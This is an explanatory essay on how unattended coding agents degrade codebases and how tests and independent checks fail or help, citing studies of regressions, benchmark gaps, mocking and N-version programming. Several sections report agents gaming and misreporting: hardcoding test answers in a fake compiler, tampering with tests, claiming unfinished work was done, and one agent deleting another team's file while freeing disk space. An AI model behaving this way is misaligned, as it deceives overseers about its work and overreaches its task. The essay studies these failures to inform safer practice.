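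Many of the errors are regressions, in which a change breaks something that worked before. Regressions made up 44% of the first failures in a chain, and 85% of those regressions broke something from an earlier request in the same chain.

One such failure happened in `cleo`, a Python library for building command-line programs. The eighth request to GPT-5.6 Sol was to add three labels that a programmer can place above a function. Two of them had to turn the function into a command when used alone, and they did. The ninth request was to let programmers combine all three on one function. The agent, now in a new conversation, checked the project's history for older behavior it ought to keep. It saw that the labels were "only just added in the latest commit", which was its own, and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. Its redesign handled the combined labels and passed all 41 visible tests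 for that part of the library. But a label used alone no longer worked, and the bug remained at the end of the chain.

### Building on agents' code and on people's code

The failures may occur because agents write code that is hard to build on. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta had each agent complete the first 4, 9 or 14 requests, with retries until the code passed every held-out test, and then gave it the next request. They also gave the same model the same request starting from the developers' own code at that point. Each model got eight attempts from each starting point.

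| Model | Success on developers' code | Success on its own code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 95.9% | −0.6 (−3.2 to +1.7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 91.2% | −3.6 (−6.6 to −1.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 91.3% | −3.3 (excludes zero) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1% | 92.8% | −2.3 (−5.2 to +0.3) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 94.0% | +0.8 (−1.9 to +3.3) |
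| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.4% | 94.0% | +0.6 (−2.4 to +3.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 94.1% | +0.4 (−2.2 to +2.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 94.6% | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.6) |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.4% | 92.8% | −0.6 (−3.5 to +1.9) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.7% | 95.0% | +0.3 (−1.5 to +2.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.2% | 89.6% | −2.6 (−5.2 to −0.2) |

The average difference is about one point, and for eight of the 11 models the data are compatible with no difference. Making the developers' tests for earlier requests visible in the repository raised success by four to five points on both kinds of code for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with clean data. The gap between the two kinds of code didn't measurably change. Keeping earlier tests where the agent can run them seems worthwhile whoever wrote the code, although agents may aim to pass visible tests instead of meeting the specification.

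However, the comparison includes only points that an agent could reach with fully correct code. Depending on the model, this excludes between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects, and agents' code might be harder to build on in exactly those projects.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents usually do worse when they build on agent-written code than on human code. The researchers deleted the bodies of some functions in existing projects and had an agent write them again. If the new version passed the existing tests, an agent then had to resolve a real issue on top of it, and the researchers compared the result with its work on the original human code. Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7. The clearest exception, a gain of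 6.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, comes from only 16 tasks. The average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, and 4.1 points for fixing bugs.

That study used older models and different checks, which may account for some of the disagreement. Patel and colleagues found that small differences in how the code validated inputs and handled errors explained the penalty best, and that standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain it. If a rewritten function rejects an empty name that the original accepted, and no test covers empty names, the function passes and the problem appears in the next task. Some of what looks like poor maintainability may therefore be errors that the tests missed.

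### What an unnoticed mistake does to the next request

Cuadron and Gupta measured the effect of such errors directly. When an agent had submitted faulty work as complete, they gave it the next request as if nothing were wrong. The requests that follow a failure may be harder, so they also had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code. The table shows how often the agent failed the new request's own tests.

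| Model | On correct code | After an unnoticed mistake | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

This is good evidence that errors in code cause new errors for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, but the effect could still be zero for Claude Fable 5.

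Whether this amounts to a spiral depends on whether the repair rate *r* in the recurrence exceeds *a*, the rate at which defects induce new ones. The differences in the table give rough values for *a*. For *r*, we can use the share of newly failing tests that the agent repaired at the next request without any hint:

| Model | *a*, roughly | *r*, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
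| GPT-6 Astra | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

By this estimate, Claude Fable 5 is on the safe side of the threshold, GPT-6 Astra is close to it, and Kimi K3 is well over it. The estimate is very crude, because *a* counts failed requests while *r* counts repaired tests, and the two come from different runs. It is probably too favorable for older mistakes, since agents made most of their repairs within one or two requests of the mistake. Across all ten models, only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

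The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed the held-out tests 8.3% of the time, barely less than the 8.6% for all submissions. Review by another agent didn't help much either. The ten models were shown correct and faulty versions of the same change and judged them correctly 53% of the time on average. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted at least 77% of the faulty versions, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

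Telling the agent only that verification had failed and allowing one repair attempt was more useful, raising average chain completion from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had been correct from the start. One round of feedback that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds that reported only failure. But the repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by three to nine percentage points.

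Held-out tests can be wrong. A model that re-examined doubtful cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures, or about 17%, to the test, usually because the test required something the request didn't specify or contradicted the request. The agents' true success rates are probably somewhat higher than measured, though no human had yet reviewed the requests. Comparisons between starting points are more reliable because they use the same tests for both. The projects were small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start, and results in a large company's codebase could be better or worse.

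### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

An experiment at Anthropic in February 2026 shows how much further agents can get with very good feedback. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. Each agent worked in its own container, claimed a task by adding a file to the shared repository, merged its changes and started again in a fresh session. The agents had no manager and could communicate only through the files.

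Agents wrote a compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. It can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Near the end of the project, the agents began to break existing functions each time they added a feature. Carlini responded by adding continuous integration and stricter rules so that agents couldn't commit changes that broke working code.

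The kernel caused a different problem. A test suite contains many independent tests, so each agent can work on a different failing one. But compiling the kernel is a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a test oracle, a reference for checking whether a program's output is right. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled those files correctly. If it failed, the script could move more of the files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Each agent could then work on different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

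This method needs a second program that already does the job correctly. Such a program exists for C because C is an old language with a written standard. A company that wants software to delete its inactive accounts has no comparable program to check against.

Several problems remained even with this feedback. The agents couldn't get the compiler to produce small enough code for the first step of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The code came to over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The project's own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs. The compiled programs also ran more slowly than programs compiled by GCC with all its optimizations switched off.

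When Carlini tried to fix some of these limitations, new features and repairs again often broke existing functions. Continuous integration can keep such changes out of the shared code, but it can't make the agent capable of writing ones that work. If a project has good checks, it will probably stop improving when the model reaches the limit of its ability, which is much better than filling up with errors.

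This account comes from a researcher at the company that makes the model, though the compiler's source code is public. The success was also less unattended than a reader might assume from the numbers, because Carlini wrote none of the compiler but put most of his effort into the tests and feedback, and kept adding tests after watching where the agents went wrong.

### Security over repeated revisions

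Security flaws are harder to catch by testing, because a program can do everything its users ask and still have a serious flaw. Suppose an agent tidies up the account software and removes the check that the person restoring an account owns it. Every test in which an owner restores an account still passes.

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed programs through ten rounds of revision by language models. Security sometimes improved, but later rounds often introduced subtler flaws that offset the gains. When prompted to improve security, the models often fixed obvious flaws but added new ones. The code generally looked more sophisticated after each round, which could mislead a developer who judged it by appearance.

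Later rounds also added flaws at a higher rate than early ones. An error spiral would produce this pattern, but so would growing complexity, since a more complicated program has more places for flaws. The study found that more complex code tended to have more flaws, but it can't separate the two explanations.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports similar results from 96 series of revisions by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Security got worse in 28.6% of cases even when the model was prompted to strengthen it. The paper attributes this to competing goals, since in each round the model also tries to make the code more complete, faster and easier to maintain, and can drop a safety check that nothing enforces. Current models may well do better than this. But the explanation doesn't depend on the model's age, and a test that fails when the ownership check disappears would protect the check from any model.

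### Drift from the intended design

A codebase can also deteriorate without any test failing or any attacker getting in. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) uses the term "agentic entropy" for a gradual drift in which each of an agent's changes works locally while the codebase moves away from its intended design. In the paper's example, a web shop requires all database requests to go through one module. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalog, and the agent adds a cache of recent results that queries the database directly. The pages load faster and the tests pass. Problems would appear later, for instance if someone added an access rule to the module and it didn't apply to the catalog.

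The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. It acknowledges that software maintained by people also tends to grow more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. But it argues that agents make the problem worse because they change code faster than people can keep up, so the people responsible gradually lose the understanding they would need to notice the drift.

Most of the experiments on growing codebases leave out a person who directs the design, so they may not reflect how serious developers work. *SlopCodeBench* and Cuadron and Gupta's chains give agents no design advice. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a researcher's account of analyzing code written in a specialized language, suggests how much such advice can help. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to patch the one failing example and to duplicate existing code. Once the researcher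 outlined a better design, the model implemented it efficiently. The project took two weeks of very long days, and the researcher estimates that it would have taken about a month without agents.

This is one researcher's experience with a model that is now a year old, and the researcher had to watch the agent closely. The agent kept using simple text patterns for decisions where they were unreliable. When the researcher told it to remove them all, it left some in and reported that they were gone. In the end the researcher stopped the agent every time a new pattern appeared on the screen.

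## When passing the tests replaces meeting the specification

No researcher is watching an overnight loop, so it needs another way to determine when a task is finished. The simplest is to rely on the agent's own report, but agents sometimes report work as complete when it isn't. The usual alternative is to count a task as done when the code passes the project's collection of tests, called the test suite. A suite usually runs in minutes, costs little, and needs no supervision.

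As agents produce more code than developers can read, the test suite becomes the main evidence that the code works. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues write in *SpecBench* (2026) that oversight then "collapses onto a single surface". The same tests are both the agent's target and the only measure of its success.

A finite suite can't settle what a program does in every situation. Suppose that only five yes-or-no facts matter when the account program decides whether to delete an account: whether in the past year the owner logged in, the owner paid a bill, another program used the account, or the company created it, and whether it is under a legal hold. That makes 32 kinds of account. A deletion rule has to answer "keep" or "delete" for each kind, and each test of a new kind rules out half of the remaining rules:

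```
kinds of account             2^5  = 32
possible deletion rules      2^32 ≈ 4,300,000,000
rules that pass 10 tests     2^22 ≈ 4,200,000
```

Nearly all of those four million rules are absurd, and no agent would write them. But they include Program A, which looks only at the last login, unless one of the ten tests happens to involve an account like the photographer's. In this toy version, 32 tests would be enough to rule out every incorrect rule, but real accounts have dates, time zones and histories, so no practical number of tests would be enough for them.

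### Who knows the right answer

A test needs an input and a test oracle to judge the output. Inputs are easy to generate, since a short script can invent a million accounts. The oracle is harder, because somebody has to know which of those accounts the program should delete. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, cite a 2015 survey that treats it as one of the fundamental open challenges in testing, and they note that most real oracles are partial. For example, "the program must not crash" applies to every input but doesn't help decide which accounts to delete.

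For a company's new rule about inactive accounts, the only full oracle is the requester, who is asleep. The agent therefore has to supply the expected answers from its own reading of the request. Suppose it takes "inactive" to mean "no login for a year" and carefully writes the tests before the code:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("days_since_login, erased", [
    (0,    False),
    (360,  False),
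    (370,  True),
    (3650, True),
])
def test_delete_inactive(days_since_login, erased):
    account = Account(last_login=days_ago(days_since_login))
    delete_inactive([account])
    assert account.is_erased == erased
```

Program A passes all four test cases, which include both sides of the one-year limit. The tests also run every line of Program A, so coverage (the share of the code that the tests execute) is 100%, but coverage can't reveal a condition missing from the code.

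The test suite has no account like the photographer's, with its nightly backups, because an agent that counts only logins as activity wouldn't give a test account any other kind. Writing the tests first doesn't help, since the tests and the code come from the same misreading. If asked for fifty more tests, the agent would probably add more login dates.

### Three ways to pass and still be wrong

The agent may have written the code in good faith but made a mistake that the tests are too weak to catch. Program A, for example, passes the suite above, but one test that included a backup program would expose its mistake.

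The agent may instead have written the code to fit the tests. In extreme cases, the program checks for the test inputs and returns the expected answers. More often, the agent builds what the tests exercise and neglects the rest of the request. Adding tests helps less here, because an agent that can run the new tests can fit the code to those as well.

The agent may instead have deleted, loosened or disabled failing tests. A passing suite is then no evidence about the program, and the remedy is to stop the agent from changing the tests.

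Researchers use "reward hacking" to mean that an agent raises its score without achieving the goal the score is meant to measure. Some reserve the term for deliberate exploits, while others include good-faith solutions that pass the tests but fail outside them, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

### When the features work only one at a time

*SlopCodeBench* hides all its tests, so it can't measure how far passing visible tests falls short of meeting the specification. Zhao and colleagues built *SpecBench* to measure this. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. After it finishes, the researchers run about 93 held-out tests that combine the same features.

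If the task is to build a database, for example, one visible test joins two tables, another groups rows, and another filters the groups. A held-out test does all three in a single query. The specification already requires such combinations, and the reference version passes both suites. The researchers then subtract one pass rate from the other:

```
gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed
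```

Three of the programs that agents wrote show what the gap can mean:

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| C compiler, genuine attempt | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| C compiler that returns stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

In the database, each feature worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. The agent had built the parts without the shared structure they needed to work together. The last program had memorized the expected results of the visible tests, so it wasn't really a compiler.

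Both compilers came from the same run. The agent wrote the genuine one first, and the loop around the agent then chose the fake because the fake scored higher on the visible tests. Any loop that keeps the best-scoring version can fail this way. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a fake that outscores every genuine version. After 50 attempts, the chance that the loop has picked a fake is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

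Nearly every agent in the benchmark scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Weaker models nearly matched stronger ones on these tests but did much worse on the held-out tests. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones under each of three outer loops, one of them modeled on the "Ralph Wiggum" technique. Giving the agents more steps didn't reliably close this gap, and in several settings the gap widened.

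Larger programs had worse gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, though.

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap" and argue that any positive gap reflects gaming, which seems too strong. A gap will also appear if combining features is harder than building them one at a time, even when the agent isn't trying to game the tests, and the researchers' own inspection found that deliberate exploits were rare. The measure also misses programs that do equally badly on both suites, since one that passes 10% of each has a gap of zero. But someone whose unattended run ends with every test passing mostly wants to know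 how much that result overstates the program's quality, and the gap measures this whether or not the agent was gaming the tests. The models tested are nearly a year old, so current ones probably have smaller gaps.

### A library that the tests never touch

Ma and colleagues at Microsoft ran a smaller experiment that shows agents neglecting part of a request that the tests couldn't check. The agent had to take a working data table for web pages, written with the React framework, and rebuild it for another framework, Angular. Users can select and sort rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The instructions required a library, meaning reusable parts that other programs can call. The existing table served as the specification, so the agent could settle questions about behavior by trying it out.

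The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests run on a demo page that is supposed to use it. Some agents couldn't run the tests, while others could but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. Half of the agents that could run them had a prompt that warned them to use the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The prompt for the other half left out that warning and some of the working guidance.

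Each combination had three runs. The last column shows how many of the four main parts (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard movement) were missing from the library, or present but unused by the demo page.

| Model | Could run the tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Parts missing or unused, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
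| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without it | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without it | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. In seven of the 11 runs where the agent did run them, at least one part of the library was missing or unused because the agent had put the working code straight into the demo page. A customer who installed one of these libraries might find that it couldn't sort, or that its sorting code had never been tested.

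To confirm this, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. With one of GPT-5.5's libraries, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed, while the same change to one of Claude's made 12 of them fail. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, but its closing report still listed the reusable parts as implemented.

Ma and colleagues don't count this as cheating. The agents built the behavior that the tests look for, and they couldn't read the tests' code. But the tests couldn't check where the working code was, and many of the agents disregarded that part of the request. Even Claude's runs with a fully working library left things out. All three of its runs without the tests included unit tests of its own and a file that lets others install the package, but none of its six runs with the tests had either.

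These results come from 18 runs of one task, so they can't show how common the problem is or whether the difference between the two models would hold elsewhere. The warning may have helped Claude, but it didn't help GPT-5.5. An unattended loop should probably check each of the requester's requirements separately, including those that don't affect the program's behavior, such as "other programs can use this".

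### Checks that copy the program

In an unattended loop, an agent will usually write those checks. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this with 291 requirements from 13 real Python projects. The agent saw each requirement, the project and a program that might not meet the requirement. It then wrote checks for the requirement and a set of situations in which to run them.

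The researchers ran the checks on the correct program, on a version that violates the requirement, and on at least one valid alternative that differs only in what the requirement leaves open. Checks counted as faithful if they rejected the violation and accepted the others. Xie and colleagues judged formal specifications in much the same way.

Suppose the requirement is to email the owner before deleting an account, and the existing program sends the email at 9 a.m. A check that requires the email at 9 a.m. would fail a correct program that sends it at noon. A check that only looks for an email would pass a program that sends it after deleting the account.

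| Model | Caught the violation | Rejected a correct program | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

These figures are, if anything, generous, because a check could still be wrong about some program that the researchers didn't try.

False alarms account for 42% to 60% of each agent's failures. They occur when a check tests for something the requirement doesn't specify, usually a detail of the program the agent was looking at. In an unattended loop, the coding agent may respond to a false alarm by changing correct code until it passes the bad check.

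An agent may miss a violation because it never tried a situation that exposes it, or because its check was too weak to detect it. To distinguish these causes, Zhong and colleagues replaced the agents' situations with ones known to expose the violation. This eliminated about two thirds of GPT-5.6 Sol's misses and about half of GLM-5.3's. Roughly three quarters of the misses remained for Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so running their checks on more inputs wouldn't have helped much.

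In the main experiment, the program the agents saw was always correct. The researchers repeated 100 of the tasks with the faulty program in its place. In both cases, they instructed the agents to follow the written requirement, not the program.

| Model | Faithful, shown the correct program | Faithful, shown the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 21% |
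| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 28% |

When a program failed their checks, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded that the checks were wrong. Claude Opus 5 caught violations in 33% of tasks, down from 66%, and rejected the correct program in 31%, up from 4%. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro instead concluded that the program was wrong. They caught almost as many violations as before but rejected the correct program much more often.

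This is strong evidence that an agent's tests can confirm a mistake already in the code. An agent writing tests for Program A would be able to see its code, and these results suggest that it would often test for what the program does. The agents in the experiment at least had a clear written requirement to compare with the program, whereas the sentence about inactive accounts gives an agent much less guidance.

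### Tests with the real parts removed

A test can also mislead when it uses a mock, a stand-in for something the program depends on, such as a database or a payment service. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and keep them from charging real cards. But whoever writes the mock decides how it behaves, so it can repeat the writer's misunderstanding of the system it replaces.

In the example of the inactive accounts, the database stores a date in 1970 for an account that nobody has used yet. Suppose an agent assumes that it stores nothing (`None` in Python):

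```python
def should_delete(account_id, database):
    last_login = database.last_login(account_id)
    return last_login is not None and last_login < one_year_ago

def test_keeps_unused_account():
    database = Mock()
    database.last_login.return_value = None
    assert not should_delete("new-employee", database)
```

The test passes because the mock returns what the agent expected. The real database returns 1970, so the program deletes the new employee's account on the first night.

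Coding agents add mocks to tests more often than other committers do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined over 1.2 million commits made in 2025 to 2,168 repositories, including 48,563 commits by agents. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for everyone else. When agents changed tests, they added mocks 36% of the time, compared with 26% for everyone else.

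In repositories where agents were especially active, the gap was slightly smaller, at 36% versus 28%, so some of the difference may come from the kind of project. The researchers identified mocks by searching the code for names such as "mock" and "fake", which measures how often authors add mocks but not how often a mock was a bad idea or hid a bug. Hora and Robbes recommend putting guidance on mocks in the agent's instruction file, an easy precaution since agents tend to follow such files. A few tests against a real database filled with invented accounts would be a more direct safeguard.

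### How often agents cheat

None of the examples with inactive accounts involves dishonesty, but agents also exploit or alter the checks on their work. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Training seems to be part of the cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that reinforcement learning raised the rate at which agents exploited shortcuts from 0.6% to 13.9%.

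The most current comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test and reports several of the rates below.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
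| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The estimates are imprecise enough that the order of the leading models could easily change. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Not all the scenarios involve tests. In one, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself.

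Even so, a spread from under 1% to over 60% is far too wide to be noise. It implies that cheating isn't inevitable when an agent works toward a score, and that developers can probably do a lot to reduce it. Models from the same company also differ greatly, so a team could make its loop much less trustworthy just by switching models.

Even a low rate of cheating makes at least one cheat likely over a long run. If an agent cheated on 0.8% of tasks, independently of one another, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks would be about 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, it would be about 98%. Agents may cheat less on ordinary development tasks than in Gray Swan's scenarios, in which case these estimates are too high.

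Independence is also a doubtful assumption, because agents copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. On new problems, with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen any work.

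A development loop's repository is similar to the shared record of submissions that Vaid's agents saw. If one agent fakes a result and the loop commits it, every later agent that reads the file sees a cheat that was accepted. Each cheat could then lead to others, starting an error spiral. Vaid's result also suggests not telling an agent that passing the tests is all that matters, although many loops are built to work that way.

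Agents also alter tests in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, and a language model labeled 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people can report only what they notice, so the count doesn't measure how often agents tamper with tests.

### What tests are still good for

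The same experiments also contain good evidence that tests help unattended agents. Claude Opus 4.7's data tables passed every test only when the agent could run the tests, and with the warning the library stayed intact as well. Agents that couldn't run the tests mostly wrote their own, but these didn't cover what happens when somebody clicks and drags in a browser. One agent considered browser tests but decided against them, reasoning that "the unit tests cover the logic".

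Zhao and colleagues also made the visible tests harder by adding some that combine features. For the database, the gap between visible and held-out results fell from 35 points to 9, presumably because the agent could build the shared structure once a failing test showed it was missing. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other programs it barely changed. More tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but needs to find out what is wrong, and to help much less when the work is too hard for it.

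Agent-written tests can also be useful, despite their false alarms. Every violation in *SpecGuardBench* had passed the project's own test suite, and the agents' checks caught between 65% and 82% of them. Each agent had to consider only one requirement at a time, which is probably easier than testing a whole feature, but a loop could also work this way.

A failing test is generally more informative than a passing one, because it shows that either the program or the test is wrong, and somebody can find out which. A passing test shows only that the program handled one situation as the test's writer expected.

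How much a team can rely on a passing test suite depends on who controls the tests. In the data-table experiment, the agents could run the tests but couldn't read or edit them. In an ordinary repository, the tests are files next to the code, so the agent that has to pass them can usually edit them. Teams can keep some scenarios hidden, plant bugs to see whether the tests fail (mutation testing), or ask another model to judge the result, but an agent that can edit the check can defeat any of these.

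## Automatic checks that the coding agent does not control

Storing a check where the coding agent can't read or edit it prevents tampering, but the check can still contain the same mistake as the agent's code. If a second agent writes the tests and also takes "inactive" to mean "no login for a year", its tests will accept Program A. A check adds assurance to the extent that its errors are independent of the coding agent's.

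### What a second check adds

Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of the errors in a program. If their misses are unrelated, the second check misses 10% of the errors that got past the first, so together they miss 1%. If they have the same blind spots, the second check catches nothing new and together they still miss 10%:

```
P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

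unrelated misses:   0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01
identical misses:   0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10
```

Most pairs of checks fall in between. In the middle column below, 5% of errors come from a misreading that every check shares, and the checks are independent on the other 95%.

| Number of checks | Unrelated misses | Half of the misses shared | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
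| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

When the checks share half of their misses, a second check is worth having, but a third adds almost nothing. A team in that position would do better to add a different kind of check than another of the same kind. A check's average miss rate can also mislead, because it may differ from how often the check misses the errors this particular agent makes.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

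Engineers relied on independence long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310's wing flap control system used a similar idea. It ran two programs side by side and disconnected if they disagreed for too long.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program that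 had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such cases. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Part of the task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Shared teaching wasn't an obvious cause either, because the common faults they first analyzed all turned up at both universities. They suspected that some parts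 of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the study had done. The study drew the fairly modest conclusion that N-version programming might still help, but by less than the assumption of independence predicts.

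### Whether language models make the same mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents from several companies writing in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests, 27 also passed all of the next million. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

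The most common fault was again geometric. The program had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by agents from different companies.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it, so the gain for a typical program was smaller than these averages suggest. Voting also can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

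*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming problems and 12 models, most of them small or old. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, a gain 44% as large as independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the gain was only 24% as large. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, where comparing programs would be most useful.

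No combination of models beat the best single model. The strongest pair had a reliability of 0.97, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. Even programs that failed on different inputs often had the same fault. In one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, instead of examining how its values were arranged.

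It isn't clear whether better models make more independent mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. On multiple-choice questions, however, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. The tasks and measures differ, so both results may be right. *Correlated Errors* also found more overlap between models from the same developer, so a checker from a different company seems safer.

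Models' errors are also more alike than people's, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. The figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Forecasting is quite different from programming, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a person's check may be more useful than its accuracy alone would imply.

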